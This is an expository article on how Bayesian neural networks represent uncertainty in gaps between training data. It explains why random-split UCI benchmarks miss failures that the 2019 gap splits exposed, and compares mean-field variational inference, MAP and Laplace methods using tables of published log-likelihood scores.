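# Bayesian neural network uncertainty in gaps in the training data, compared with random splits

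## Bayesian neural networks and the random-split tests used before 2019

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, whereas an ordinary trained network has one fixed value for each weight. It averages the predictions of many weight settings that fit the training data reasonably well, and the spread of those predictions serves as an error bar. The error bar is narrow near the training data, where the predictions have to be similar, and should widen far from the data, where they can differ.

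A Bayesian neural network's uncertainty should increase in a gap, meaning a region without training data that lies between regions with plenty. Researchers call this extra uncertainty in-between uncertainty. It matters most for data with few input dimensions, such as measurements over space and time, where users often want a prediction at an unobserved point between observed ones. Before 2019, researchers mostly judged Bayesian networks for regression on random splits, in which the test points are sampled uniformly from the whole dataset. Several methods scored well, but the scores carried almost no information about the methods' uncertainty in gaps.

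### Prior, likelihood, posterior and prediction

Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015), in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*, set out a regression model whose basic form the later work on gaps shares. A dataset D holds N inputs x₁, …, x_N, each a list of numbers, and one target yₙ for each input. The model assumes

yₙ = f(xₙ; θ) + εₙ, with εₙ ~ N(0, σ²),

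where f is the output of the network, θ stands for all its weights and biases, and εₙ is random observation noise with variance σ². The likelihood p(D | θ) is the product of the Gaussian densities of the targets around the network's outputs, so it is high for weights whose function passes close to the data. The prior p(θ) gives the plausibility of each weight setting before any data arrive. The usual choice is an independent Gaussian with mean zero for every weight. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data:

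p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D).

A prediction at a new input x* then averages over the posterior:

p(y* | x*, D) = ∫ p(y* | x*, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

The integral runs over every weight in the network, and with nonlinear hidden units it has no closed form. Titterington (2004), in *Bayesian Methods for Neural Networks and Related Models*, reviewed three groups of methods for approximating it: Gaussian approximations, Markov chain Monte Carlo and variational approximations. Many of these methods end by drawing weight settings, often 100 or so, from an approximate posterior and averaging their predictive densities.

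### Observation noise and function variance

The width of a Bayesian error bar has two sources. In 1995 Williams, Qazaz and colleagues, in *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*, wrote the variance of a prediction as a sum:

predictive variance at x = function variance at x + noise variance.

The noise variance describes the scatter of repeated measurements at the same input, and more data do not reduce it. The function variance is the variance of the network's output at x that comes from uncertainty about the weights, and it shrinks with more data near x. In-between uncertainty comes only from the function variance, at least in models that assume the same noise level everywhere, as the benchmark models of this period did.

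Williams and colleagues worked out how data reduce the function variance in models that are linear in their weights, where the calculation is exact. Let C(x, x′) be the prior covariance between the function's values at two inputs. After a single observation at x₁, the function variance at x is

C(x, x) − C(x, x₁)² / (C(x₁, x₁) + σ²).

Suppose the prior function variance is 100 everywhere and the noise variance is 1. Observing a data point at x₁ reduces the function variance there from 100 to 0.99. The variance drops only to about 75 at an input whose function value has a prior correlation of 0.5 with the value at x₁, and it stays at 100 where the correlation is zero. The prior covariance therefore determines how far a data point's influence reaches, and a gap wider than that should keep most of its prior uncertainty.

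### Ways of approximating the posterior

Maximum a posteriori (MAP) training, the simplest method, finds the single most probable weight setting and does not approximate the posterior's spread. With a Gaussian prior, MAP amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. Its function variance is zero everywhere, so its error bars consist only of observation noise.

The Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian around the MAP weights. Its covariance is the inverse of the curvature of the negative log posterior at that point, so the variance is smaller in directions where the posterior falls off more steeply. *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992) used this approach to put error bars on weights and outputs. To make predictions, one can sample weights from the Gaussian, or replace the network with its first-order expansion around the MAP weights,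 a variant called linearised Laplace.

Variational inference turns the problem into optimisation. In 1993 Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, added Gaussian noise to the weights and adapted its level during training, trading the expected squared error against the amount of information in the weights. The modern form picks a family of simple distributions q(θ) and maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

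ELBO(q) = Σₙ E_q[log p(yₙ | xₙ, θ)] − KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ)).

The first term measures how well weights drawn from q fit the data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from the prior, which measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero only when they are the same. The ELBO equals log p(D) minus the KL divergence of q from the true posterior. Since log p(D) does not depend on q, raising the ELBO brings q closer to the posterior.

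Mean-field variational inference (MFVI) restricts q to Gaussians in which all weights are independent, so it fits two numbers per weight, a mean and a variance. Full-covariance variational inference also allows Gaussians with correlated weights, and the number of values it fits grows with the square of the number of weights. For a network with 13 inputs and one hidden layer of 50 units, which has 751 weights and biases, MFVI fits 1,502 numbers and the full-covariance version fits 283,127. In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) ran the full-covariance version only on networks with one hidden layer because training took so long.

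Monte Carlo (MC) dropout switches off hidden units at random during both training and prediction. Each pass through the network gives a different output, and the user treats the spread of outputs as a measure of uncertainty. One can treat the random switching as a distribution over weights, in which whole columns of a weight matrix are either present or zero. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) used this view to analyse MC dropout as a form of variational inference in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, though they noted that dropout's training objective is not strictly an evidence lower bound (ELBO).

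Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws weights from the posterior itself. It proposes moves through weight space using gradients and momentum, and accepts or rejects each one so that, over a long run, the weights it visits follow the posterior. Each decision requires computing the likelihood of the whole dataset, so researchers mostly use HMC as a reference on small networks.

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several ordinary networks that start from different random weights. It has no explicit posterior, but the networks' predictions still differ when they all train on the same data, because the starting weights and the random order of the training examples lead them to different solutions.

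A Gaussian process also provides a reference for comparison. It is a model in which the function's values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A Bayesian network approaches a Gaussian process as its layers get wider, if the prior variance of each weight is inversely proportional to the number of inputs to its layer. For regression with Gaussian noise, the Gaussian process's predictions can be computed exactly, in time that grows with the cube of the number of observations. The scaling of the prior matters in practice. Foong, Burt and colleagues pointed out that with a prior variance of 1 on every weight, a network with four hidden layers of 50 units has a prior standard deviation of about 1,000 at the origin. The targets are usually preprocessed to have a standard deviation of 1.

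### Test log-likelihood and calibration

The usual score for these models is the test log-likelihood: the average log density, in nats, that the model gives to the held-out targets. Higher is better. For a Gaussian prediction with mean m and standard deviation s, the log density of a target y is

−½ log(2π) − log s − (y − m)² / (2s²).

The middle term penalizes error bars that are too wide, and the last term penalizes error bars that are too narrow for the model's errors. The last term grows with the square of the error, so a target ten predicted standard deviations from the mean lowers the log-likelihood by 50 nats.

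Calibration is agreement between stated and observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, its 90% intervals contain 90% of the targets.

Ranking models by test log-likelihood can put a badly calibrated model ahead of a well-calibrated one. Suppose model A makes Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1 but predicts a standard deviation of 0.6, and model B makes Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 3 and predicts 3. Model B is perfectly calibrated, with an expected log-likelihood of −2.52. Model A is overconfident, so its 90% intervals extend only 0.99 to either side of the mean and contain about 68% of the targets. Its expected log-likelihood is still 0.72 nats better, at −1.80, because the gain from its smaller errors outweighs the penalty for its overconfidence.

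Calibration over a whole test set is an average, so it can also hide poor calibration in sparse regions. For example, a model's 90% intervals might contain 91% of the targets in well-covered regions but only 40% in sparse ones. If 98% of the test points lie in well-covered regions and 2% in sparse ones, overall coverage is still 90%, and the model passes the calibration test.

### The UCI regression benchmark

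The standard test came from Hernández-Lobato and Adams, who used ten public regression datasets. Most were from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) machine learning repository, which gave the benchmark its name. The smallest dataset, on the hydrodynamics of yachts, has 308 points, and the largest, on the release years of songs, has 515,345. Each has between 4 and 90 inputs. All the networks had one hidden layer, with 50 units for most datasets and 100 for the two largest.

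For each dataset, they trained on a random 90% of the points and tested on the other 10%. They averaged the results over 20 such splits, except for the protein dataset, which had 5, and the song dataset, which had one. They scaled inputs and targets to zero mean and unit variance on the training set, and trained each method for 40 passes over the training data. For methods with settings to tune, they chose the settings using a random 20% of the training points as a validation set.

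Hernández-Lobato and Adams's method, probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), keeps an independent Gaussian for each weight. It passes means and variances forward through the network, computes the probability of the target, and updates each weight's mean and variance from the gradients. They compared PBP with an earlier form of variational inference that also uses independent Gaussians. The earlier method did badly, which they attributed to noise from its random sampling. Better ways of computing the gradients later improved the results of variational inference. The table compares their 2015 results with those that Foong, Li and colleagues obtained in 2019 on the same kind of split, for networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise).

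| Dataset | Points | Inputs | Early variational inference, 2015 | PBP, 2015 | MFVI, 2019 | MAP, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 308 | 6 | −3.44 | −1.63 | −1.09 | −2.30 |
| Boston housing | 506 | 13 | −2.90 | −2.57 | −2.55 | −2.71 |
| Energy | 768 | 8 | −2.39 | −2.04 | −0.75 | −1.02 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 8 | −3.39 | −3.16 | −3.08 | −3.17 |
| Red wine | 1,599 | 11 | −0.98 | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.98 |
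| Kin8nm | 8,192 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| Power plant | 9,568 | 4 | −2.89 | −2.84 | −2.82 | −2.82 |
| Naval | 11,934 | 16 | 3.73 | 3.73 | 6.04 | 5.75 |
| Protein | 45,730 | 9 | −2.99 | −2.97 | −2.91 | −2.92 |
| Song year | 515,345 | 90 | −3.62 | −3.60 | – | – |

*Average test log-likelihood on random splits; higher is better.*

MFVI beat the older variational method on all nine datasets that both groups ran, although both methods use independent Gaussians. Some of the gain may come from longer training, since the 2019 runs made 50 to 2,000 passes over the data and the earlier runs made 40. Foong and colleagues described MFVI as state of the art in nonlinear regression. In comparisons from 2016 and 2018, it had often outperformed PBP, ensembles and a stochastic-gradient sampling method, and it was competitive with MC dropout. Test log-likelihood falls when a model is overconfident,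 so a high score looked like evidence of good uncertainty estimates as well as good accuracy.

The last column makes that reading doubtful. MAP has no weight uncertainty, yet it comes within 0.3 nats of MFVI on eight of the nine datasets, and within 0.03 on the wine, kin8nm, power and protein data. The difference is large only on the yacht data, the smallest set. A MAP network does learn a noise variance from the data, and on test points that resemble the training points, one well-chosen noise level gives error bars of about the right width.

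Hernández-Lobato and Adams ran a second test that depended more on weight uncertainty. They trained small networks on 20 points, then added nine more one at a time, each time taking the candidate with the highest predictive variance under the method being tested. They compared the result with adding nine random points. For PBP on the yacht data, the root mean squared error (the typical size of an error) was 4.06 with chosen points and 5.39 with random ones. They also found significant gains for PBP on the Boston, energy and power data, and for HMC on the same four datasets. Independent Gaussians can therefore give variances that rank candidate points usefully. But ranking points is easier than getting the size of the variances right, and it did not always help even HMC, the reference method. On the concrete data, HMC's error was larger with chosen points (11.48) than with random ones (10.56).

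### Early warnings about independent weights

Researchers have doubted whether correlations between weights can be ignored since the Laplace approximation was first applied to neural networks. Keeping only the diagonal of the curvature matrix saves computation but treats the weights as independent. Hernández-Lobato and Adams did this for the Laplace method in their experiments and found that it performed poorly because it no longer set the noise level and prior variance correctly. They added that MacKay had observed the same failure in 1992. Using the full covariance matrix fixes the problem but requires much more computation.

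An example with two weights shows how an approximate posterior that treats weights as independent can misstate uncertainty. Suppose that under the true posterior each weight has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.95. Their difference then has a variance of 0.1, and their sum has a variance of 3.9. Variational inference with an independent Gaussian gives each weight a variance of 1 − 0.95², or about 0.1, so the sum and the difference both get a variance of 0.195. The error bar is a little too wide at inputs like the training data, where the output depends on the difference, but the variance is too small by a factor of 20 at an unfamiliar input where the output depends on the sum. A test set of familiar inputs would not reveal the second error.

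A more public warning came from *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018), which compared approximate posteriors on contextual bandits, where an algorithm sees some information, picks one of several actions, and learns the reward of that action only. The algorithms mostly used Thompson sampling, which draws one weight setting from the approximate posterior, takes the action with the highest predicted reward under those weights, and updates the posterior with the result. If the function variance is too small for rarely tried actions, the algorithm may never try them again, even if they give higher rewards.

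MFVI had a leading reputation on the UCI data, but its standard form, Bayes by Backprop, finished in the bottom half on the bandit problems. Its three versions had mean ranks between 34.4 and 39.8, where lower is better and choosing at random ranked 51. Plain networks with no weight uncertainty, which always took the action with the highest predicted reward, did better, ranking between 28.7 and 30.7. NeuralLinear, which trains an ordinary network and then does exact Bayesian linear regression on its last hidden layer, ranked between 17.4 and 22.4.

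Riquelme and colleagues attributed this mainly to incomplete optimisation rather than to the independence assumption. A bandit algorithm, they argued, has to act before its variances have settled, whereas in ordinary regression one can finish training before making predictions. They repeated the comparison with a linear model, for which one can compute both the exact posterior and the best independent Gaussian approximation, and the two performed almost alike. Bayes by Backprop did worse than either and improved slowly with more training. The number of training steps made far more difference than the independence assumption.

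That conclusion holds for the linear control, but the control could not have revealed a loss of in-between uncertainty. In Bayesian linear regression, the function variance is convex in the inputs even under the exact posterior, so along a line between two points it never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. There is therefore no rise in uncertainty between two clusters for an approximation to remove. The bandit results showed that a good UCI score did not guarantee useful uncertainty, but not how much of the failure came from the approximation itself.

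### Why random splits cannot test gaps

Foong, Li and colleagues traced the contrast between the two kinds of result to how the benchmark forms its test sets. A uniform sample of a dataset has the same distribution as the rest of it, so any region that is empty in the full dataset is also empty in the test set. Where there is data, the test set almost always takes only about a tenth of the points in a region, so plenty of training points remain around each test point.

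A one-dimensional example shows how much closer test points are to the training data in a random split than in a gap split. Suppose 1,000 points are spread uniformly over the interval from 0 to 1 and 100 are held out at random. Away from the ends of the interval, the chance that a test point has no training point within distance r is (1 − 2r)⁹⁰⁰, or roughly e^(−1800r). The mean distance to the nearest training point is therefore about 1/1800, or 0.0006, and only about one test point in 90 is further than 0.0025 from a training point. The 2019 gap splits instead hold out the middle third of the data for one input feature at a time. If the points between 1/3 and 2/3 are held out in this example, a test point is on average a quarter of the gap's width from the nearer edge, so its mean distance to the training data is about 1/12, or 0.083, roughly 150 times as far as in the random split.

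Repeating the random split twenty times gives twenty estimates of performance close to the data, not in gaps. If a region fixed in advance contains a share p of the data, the chance that all 900 training points miss it and a given test point lands in it is p(1 − p)⁹⁰⁰, which is never more than about 0.0004.

With more inputs, test points can be far from their nearest neighbours, as many are in the Boston data, which has 506 points in 13 dimensions. But the training points are just as isolated from one another, and so are the validation points used to choose the noise level and other settings. A model can therefore learn how large its errors usually are at that degree of isolation without any function variance, and no test points are systematically further out.

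The log-likelihood is also insensitive to function variance at such points. Williams and colleagues showed that the average function variance at the training inputs equals the noise variance multiplied by γ/N, where γ is the effective number of parameters and cannot exceed the number of weights. The result is exact for models that are linear in their weights. It carries over to neural networks if one approximates the posterior by a Gaussian and simplifies the curvature matrix in the usual way. They concluded that where data are dense, the noise term dwarfs the contribution of the weights. They were not writing about train-test splits, but the benchmark's own dimensions show what follows for one. The network for the power plant data has 301 weights and about 8,600 training points, so its function variance averages at most 3.5% of the noise variance at the training inputs, and test points from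 the same distribution should differ little from that. (For the smallest datasets, where the weights outnumber the training points, the bound gives no such guarantee.)

If a model leaves out the function variance, its expected loss in log-likelihood is ½(r − 1 − log r) nats per test point, where r is the correct predictive variance divided by the predicted one. For r = 1.035, the loss is 0.0003 nats. Hernández-Lobato and Adams reported a standard error of 0.009 nats for PBP on the power plant data, thirty times as large, so a loss of this size would have been too small to detect with twenty random splits. In a gap where the function variance is 99 times the noise variance, r is 100 and the loss is 47 nats per test point.

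## 2019: the gap splits and their first results

At a machine learning workshop in 2019, Foong, Li and colleagues presented the gap splits and their results on the ten UCI datasets except the song data. On seven datasets, MFVI scored slightly or moderately worse than on random splits. It failed badly on the other two, the energy data and the naval data (which describe a ship's gas turbine). On the naval data, its average score fell from 6 nats per test point on random splits to almost −2,000 on gap splits.

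### How a gap split works

A dataset with D input features has D gap splits, one for each feature. The procedure for one split is:

1. Sort all the data points by the value of the chosen feature.
2. Take the middle third of the sorted points as the test set.
3. Set aside 10% of the outer two thirds as a validation set, train on the rest with each candidate group of settings, and keep the settings that do best on the validation set.
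4. Train again with those settings on all of the outer two thirds, and compute the average log-likelihood of the test points.

The yacht dataset, for instance, has 308 points and six features, so it has six gap splits. Each split has about 103 test points and 205 outer points, of which about 20 are used for validation. A dataset's final score is the average over its splits.

The validation points come from the same outer regions as the training points, so tuning cannot fit a model's error bars to the gap. This keeps the test fair, but it also means that validation is little help in choosing settings that matter mainly in the gap, such as the width of the prior.

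The procedure removes a third of the points, but the gap does not always cover a third of the feature's range. If the feature is spread evenly, the gap is a third of its range, or 1.15 standard deviations. If it has a bell-shaped distribution, the points are densest in the middle and the gap is only 0.86 standard deviations wide. Each split is also based on only one feature, so a test point can lie in the gap for that feature and still have training points close to it in all the others. *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (2020) points out that a model needs no extra uncertainty in the gap if the chosen feature does not help to predict the target.

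Foong and colleagues proposed that a satisfactory method should score well on the random splits, which shows that it fits the data, and avoid catastrophically poor scores on the gap splits, which shows that its uncertainty increases in the gap. The first requirement is needed because a model with very wide error bars everywhere could meet the second.

The splits are still in use. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) uses them on eight of the nine datasets, again holding out the middle third.

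### The networks and their settings

All the networks had one or two hidden layers of 50 units each. The activation function was either the rectified linear unit (ReLU) or tanh, a smooth S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. Foong and colleagues ran MAP and MFVI with both functions at both depths, and full-covariance variational inference with both functions but only one hidden layer.

Foong and colleagues ran the Laplace approximation only on tanh networks, both in its linearised form and with weights sampled from the Gaussian ("sampled Laplace" below). They left out ReLU because a ReLU network's gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, and on toy data the error bars of linearised Laplace jumped there too.

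They scaled inputs and targets to zero mean and unit variance, and every method learned its own noise variance during training. The methods did not all choose from the same settings:

- MAP and Laplace chose between prior standard deviations of 1 and 2 for the weights. The variational methods always used 1.
- MAP trained for 20, 40 or 100 passes over the data, because Foong and colleagues expected it to benefit from stopping early. Laplace trained for 40 to 400 passes.
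- The variational methods trained for 500 to 2,000 passes on the smaller datasets and 50 to 200 on the larger ones, which include naval.

These differences are modest, but they mean that the approximation to the posterior may not fully explain why two methods score differently. For example, a wider prior leaves more function variance in a region without data, and Laplace was the only Bayesian method for which a wider prior could be chosen.

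### Scores on naval and energy

The table gives the one-layer results for the two datasets where methods failed.

| Method | Naval, random split | Naval, gap split | Energy, random split | Energy, gap split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP, ReLU | 5.75 ± 0.05 | −885.51 ± 187.94 | −1.02 ± 0.05 | −67.81 ± 39.06 |
| MAP, tanh | 5.48 ± 0.05 | −260.25 ± 47.20 | −1.12 ± 0.05 | −104.53 ± 61.60 |
| MFVI, ReLU | 6.04 ± 0.11 | −1961.52 ± 447.82 | −0.75 ± 0.03 | −42.43 ± 24.25 |
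| MFVI, tanh | 5.79 ± 0.14 | −385.33 ± 82.47 | −0.82 ± 0.03 | −100.16 ± 59.45 |
| Full covariance, ReLU | 3.82 ± 0.02 | −2.01 ± 1.09 | −1.42 ± 0.01 | −16.35 ± 8.32 |
| Full covariance, tanh | 3.37 ± 0.00 | 2.18 ± 0.13 | −1.76 ± 0.02 | −9.22 ± 4.18 |
| Linearised Laplace, tanh | 6.40 ± 0.06 | −15.66 ± 4.26 | −0.82 ± 0.03 | −6.49 ± 2.81 |
| Sampled Laplace, tanh | 3.19 ± 0.05 | 2.20 ± 0.14 | −2.77 ± 0.02 | −14.08 ± 7.03 |

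*Average test log-likelihood in nats, with one standard error, for networks with one hidden layer; higher is better.*

MFVI and linearised Laplace score similarly on the random splits of the naval data, at 6.04 and 6.40 nats, but differ by more than 1,900 nats on the gap splits. MFVI with ReLU also does worse on the gap splits than MAP, which has no weight uncertainty. Because MFVI scores better than MAP on the random splits, choosing between them by that score would give the worse model in the gap.

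Adding a second hidden layer did not fix the failure. On the naval gap splits, two-layer MFVI scored −1119.13 with ReLU and −205.93 with tanh, and two-layer linearised Laplace scored −20.76.

Foong and colleagues concluded that linearised Laplace was the only method that both did well on the random splits and did not fail catastrophically on the gap splits. They attributed MFVI's failure to its assumption that the weights are independent, and supported this with a proof for a simplified network and experiments on toy data.

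### What a score of −1,961 nats means

The naval scores on random splits are positive because the target varies over a very small range, so probability densities can be far above 1. The scores can be converted into errors by assuming that every prediction is a single Gaussian of the same width. These assumptions make the result only illustrative.

If a model's errors are as large as its predicted standard deviation s, its expected log-likelihood is

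−½ log(2π) − log s − ½.

Setting this equal to MFVI's random-split score of 6.04 gives s ≈ 0.00058. Now suppose the model keeps that width in the gap, where its typical error is z standard deviations. Its score is then

−½ log(2π) − log s − z²/2 = 6.54 − z²/2,

and a score of −1961.52 requires z ≈ 63. The root mean squared error in the gap would be about 0.036, although the error bars still promised 0.00058. For comparison, a calibrated Gaussian puts about 99.7% of its targets within three standard deviations.

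Errors of this size are possible but very large for the problem. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Condition Based Maintenance of Naval Propulsion Plants* (2014), the dataset has two possible targets, which describe wear in the turbine system. The compressor coefficient runs from 0.95 to 1 and the turbine coefficient from 0.975 to 1, so an error of 0.036 is almost three quarters of the compressor's range and more than the turbine's whole range. Foong and colleagues did not publish root mean squared errors, but Ober and Rasmussen (2019), in *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, trained MAP networks on the same gap splits and measured errors of the same order of magnitude, 0.02 with one hidden layer and 0.03 with two.

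The same arithmetic suggests why MFVI scored worse than MAP. MAP's random-split score of 5.75 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.00077, and its gap score to errors of about 42 standard deviations, or 0.033, which is nearly the same as MFVI's 0.036. But the penalty depends on the square of the ratio of error to standard deviation, and MFVI's standard deviation is a quarter smaller. If MFVI had made the same errors as MAP, its smaller standard deviation would still have accounted for about two thirds of the difference between the two scores. A model that fits the familiar data more closely learns a smaller noise variance, so it is penalized more for the same error in the gap unless its function variance increases there.

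A log-likelihood of −1,961 is not more than twice as bad as −886 in any practical sense, because error bars that are too narrow by a factor of 42 are already useless. The log-likelihood has no lower limit and its penalty grows with the square of the error, so models that have all failed can still get very different scores.

The averages also hide large differences between splits. MFVI's standard error of 448 on naval implies that its scores varied by roughly 1,700 nats from one split to another. On energy, which has eight splits, its mean was −42 and its standard error was 24. Six splits scoring −5 and two scoring −154 would give about those figures. Other patterns would too, but the large standard errors on energy suggest that the low averages there came mostly from gaps in a few features.

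### Why the naval gap is so difficult

The construction of the naval dataset explains much of this. Its creators ran a numerical simulator of a frigate at speeds from 3 to 27 knots in steps of 3, and varied both wear coefficients in steps of 0.001. That gives 9 speeds, 51 compressor values and 26 turbine values. The dataset has 11,934 points, which equals 9 × 51 × 26, so it is a complete grid with 1,326 points at each speed.

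Sorting by speed and removing the middle third removes exactly the data at 12, 15 and 18 knots. The model trains on speeds up to 9 knots and from 21 knots upward, and has to infer engine wear at the speeds in between. Its inputs include torques, temperatures, pressures and fuel flow, which probably change a lot with speed and only slightly with wear. A small error in how the model relates an input to speed can therefore cause a large error in its estimate of wear.

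Foong, Burt and colleagues found in 2020 that most of the variance in the naval inputs lies along a single direction, and that the inputs form clusters. Both findings are consistent with nine speeds dominating the dataset. They also make it more likely that some points lie roughly between others, which is uncommon in data with many independent features. Such a dataset resembles the one-dimensional case of two groups of points with a gap between them.

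The naval splits are not independent tests. The ship's speed is a linear function of the simulator's lever position, so sorting by either one removes the same three speeds from the training data. Other measurements that rise steadily with speed would give similar splits. Averaging over the features therefore counts much the same test several times, and the standard errors probably understate how much the result depends on this one gap.

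The simulated data also help explain why the failures are so large. A network can fit the simulator's output almost perfectly, and MFVI's implied error bar of 0.00058 is smaller than the 0.001 step between neighbouring target values. With ordinary measurement noise, the error bars would have been wider, and the same errors in the gap would have lowered the log-likelihood by far fewer nats. *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (2022) tested five of the gap datasets, and naval was again the one on which MAP and variational inference failed completely.

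### The seven datasets with no catastrophe

On the other seven datasets, MFVI and linearised Laplace perform about equally well in the gap.

| Dataset | MFVI ReLU, random | MFVI ReLU, gap | Linearised Laplace tanh, random | Linearised Laplace tanh, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | −2.82 ± 0.01 | −2.88 ± 0.03 | −2.83 ± 0.01 | −2.89 ± 0.02 |
| Red wine | −0.96 ± 0.01 | −0.96 ± 0.01 | −0.97 ± 0.02 | −0.96 ± 0.01 |
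| Kin8nm | 1.12 ± 0.01 | 1.05 ± 0.03 | 1.23 ± 0.01 | 1.14 ± 0.02 |
| Protein | −2.91 ± 0.00 | −3.04 ± 0.02 | −2.89 ± 0.00 | −3.09 ± 0.03 |
| Boston housing | −2.55 ± 0.10 | −2.69 ± 0.03 | −2.57 ± 0.05 | −2.79 ± 0.05 |
| Concrete | −3.08 ± 0.03 | −3.50 ± 0.07 | −3.05 ± 0.04 | −3.53 ± 0.07 |
| Yacht | −1.09 ± 0.10 | −1.61 ± 0.14 | −1.01 ± 0.05 | −1.33 ± 0.15 |

*Average test log-likelihood in nats, with one standard error, for networks with one hidden layer; higher is better.*

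On the gap splits, linearised Laplace is ahead by an average of 0.03 nats over these seven datasets, and the difference is the same with two hidden layers. It does better on yacht and kin8nm and worse on Boston and protein. The wine scores hardly change between the two kinds of split, and the power plant scores fall by only 0.06 nats for both methods.

This is weak evidence that MFVI has good in-between uncertainty on these datasets, because MAP also does well on several of them. On the gap splits, MAP with ReLU scores −2.84 on power, −3.05 on protein and −0.98 on wine, level with the Bayesian methods. MAP's error bars have the same width everywhere, so its score can hold up in the gap only if its errors there are about as large as elsewhere. Even a method with perfect function variance would therefore have improved little on MAP on these three datasets.

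Ober and Rasmussen's error measurements support this explanation. The root mean squared error of their one-layer NeuralLinear models (the type that did well in the bandit comparison) was similar on the random and gap splits for wine (0.64 and 0.63) and power (4.01 and 4.25), but rose from 0.44 to 3.09 for energy. Holding out a third of the data does not always create a region where the network predicts badly. On wine and power, it seems that either the outer data determine the function in the middle well enough or the features used for the split have little to do with the target.

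Seven of the nine datasets mostly test whether a method becomes too uncertain in a gap where its predictions are still accurate. Only energy and naval test whether it becomes uncertain enough in a gap where its predictions are wrong, and the evidence against MFVI on real data comes from those two.

The evidence on the energy dataset is also less firm than the averages suggest. Two-layer MFVI with ReLU scored −23.42 ± 18.71, compared with −6.34 ± 3.49 for linearised Laplace, and Foong and colleagues counted both among the best results, within one standard error. Both methods were tested on the same eight splits, so comparing them split by split would have been more precise than comparing their averages. The differences on the naval dataset, by contrast, are many times larger than their standard errors.

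### How much of the difference comes from the activation function

The headline comparison on naval is between MFVI with ReLU, which scores −1961.52, and linearised Laplace with tanh, which scores −15.66. The two differ in activation function as well as approximate posterior. Switching MFVI to tanh raises its score to −385.33, which removes about four fifths of the difference. MAP also improves with tanh, from −885.51 to −260.25. When both methods use tanh, MFVI is still 370 nats behind linearised Laplace, so the activation function does not explain the whole difference, but the mismatch makes MFVI's failure look several times larger.

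Tanh is not safer than ReLU in general. On the energy gap splits, one-layer MFVI scored −100.16 with tanh and −42.43 with ReLU, although the standard errors are too large to be sure which is better.

The fairest comparison for linearised Laplace is with MAP and tanh. Linearised Laplace starts from a MAP network and keeps its output as the mean prediction. It changes only the variance, which becomes

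σ² + g(x*)ᵀ Σ g(x*),

where g(x*) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights, and Σ is the covariance of the Gaussian around the MAP weights. The second term is the function variance. It is large at inputs where the output depends on combinations of weights that the training data left uncertain. On the naval gap splits, MAP with tanh scored −260.25 and linearised Laplace −15.66. The two runs used different training lengths, so their mean predictions were not identical, but most of the 245 nats probably come from the added function variance. This is better evidence for the value of in-between uncertainty than the comparison with MFVI and ReLU.

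### Good gap scores from poor fits

Sampled Laplace (2.20) and full-covariance variational inference (2.18), both with one tanh layer, scored highest on the naval gap splits. Both methods fit the data poorly, scoring 3.19 and 3.37 on the random splits, about 3 nats below MFVI and linearised Laplace. Foong and colleagues attributed the full-covariance method's poor fit to difficulties in optimising it, and noted that sampled Laplace was already known to underfit severely.

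Wide error bars can keep such a model from scoring very badly in the gap, even if it is no more uncertain there than elsewhere. The full-covariance score of 3.37 corresponds to a width of about 0.0083, fourteen times MFVI's. At that width, an error of 0.015 lowers the log-likelihood by less than 2 nats, compared with about 340 at MFVI's width.

A forecast that ignores the inputs shows how easy these scores are to reach. If it always predicts the average target and uses the target's standard deviation as its error bar, it scores 2.8 nats for the compressor coefficient (standard deviation 0.0147) and 3.5 nats for the turbine coefficient (0.0075). It would score the same in the gap when the split is by speed, because every speed occurs with every combination of wear. None of the fourteen models that Foong and colleagues ran averaged as much as 2.8 nats on the naval gap splits.

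Underfitting does not reliably protect against poor gap scores either. Two-layer sampled Laplace had a poor random-split score on naval, 3.80, and still fell to −51.99 in the gap. On energy, one-layer sampled Laplace dropped from −2.77, the lowest random-split score in the table, to −14.08. Requiring a good random-split score excludes these methods and is a necessary part of the test.

### What linearised Laplace leaves unsolved

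Linearised Laplace's score on the naval dataset falls from 6.40 on random splits to −15.66 on gap splits with one hidden layer, and from 6.29 to −20.76 with two. It meets the double requirement only if a drop of 22 nats does not count as catastrophic. If its typical error in the gap was 0.02 or 0.03, as in Ober and Rasmussen's MAP networks, its error bars were too narrow by a factor of about six. The forecast that ignores the inputs would have scored more than 18 nats higher. Linearised Laplace was far less overconfident than MFVI, but its 90% intervals in this gap would have been of little use.

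A score of this size doesn't prove in-between uncertainty either. Ober and Rasmussen's one-layer MAP network, which has no function variance, scored −12.06 ± 4.98 on the same naval gap splits, slightly better than linearised Laplace had done. The improvement over Foong and colleagues' −885.51 must therefore have come from training and tuning, through smaller errors or a larger learned noise variance. Its random-split score was lower than theirs, at 5.19. Linearised Laplace has a clear advantage over MAP within Foong and colleagues' experiments, where the two had more similar training. Across papers, naval scores reflect the noise level as much as the method.

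The 2019 tables also have no reference for the exact posterior, because Foong and colleagues did not run HMC on any of the nine datasets. The scores therefore cannot show how well a Bayesian network with accurate inference would have done on naval or energy, or whether its error bars would have been wide enough. They did run HMC on a one-dimensional toy dataset with two clusters of points, where its uncertainty increased between the clusters and MFVI's did not.

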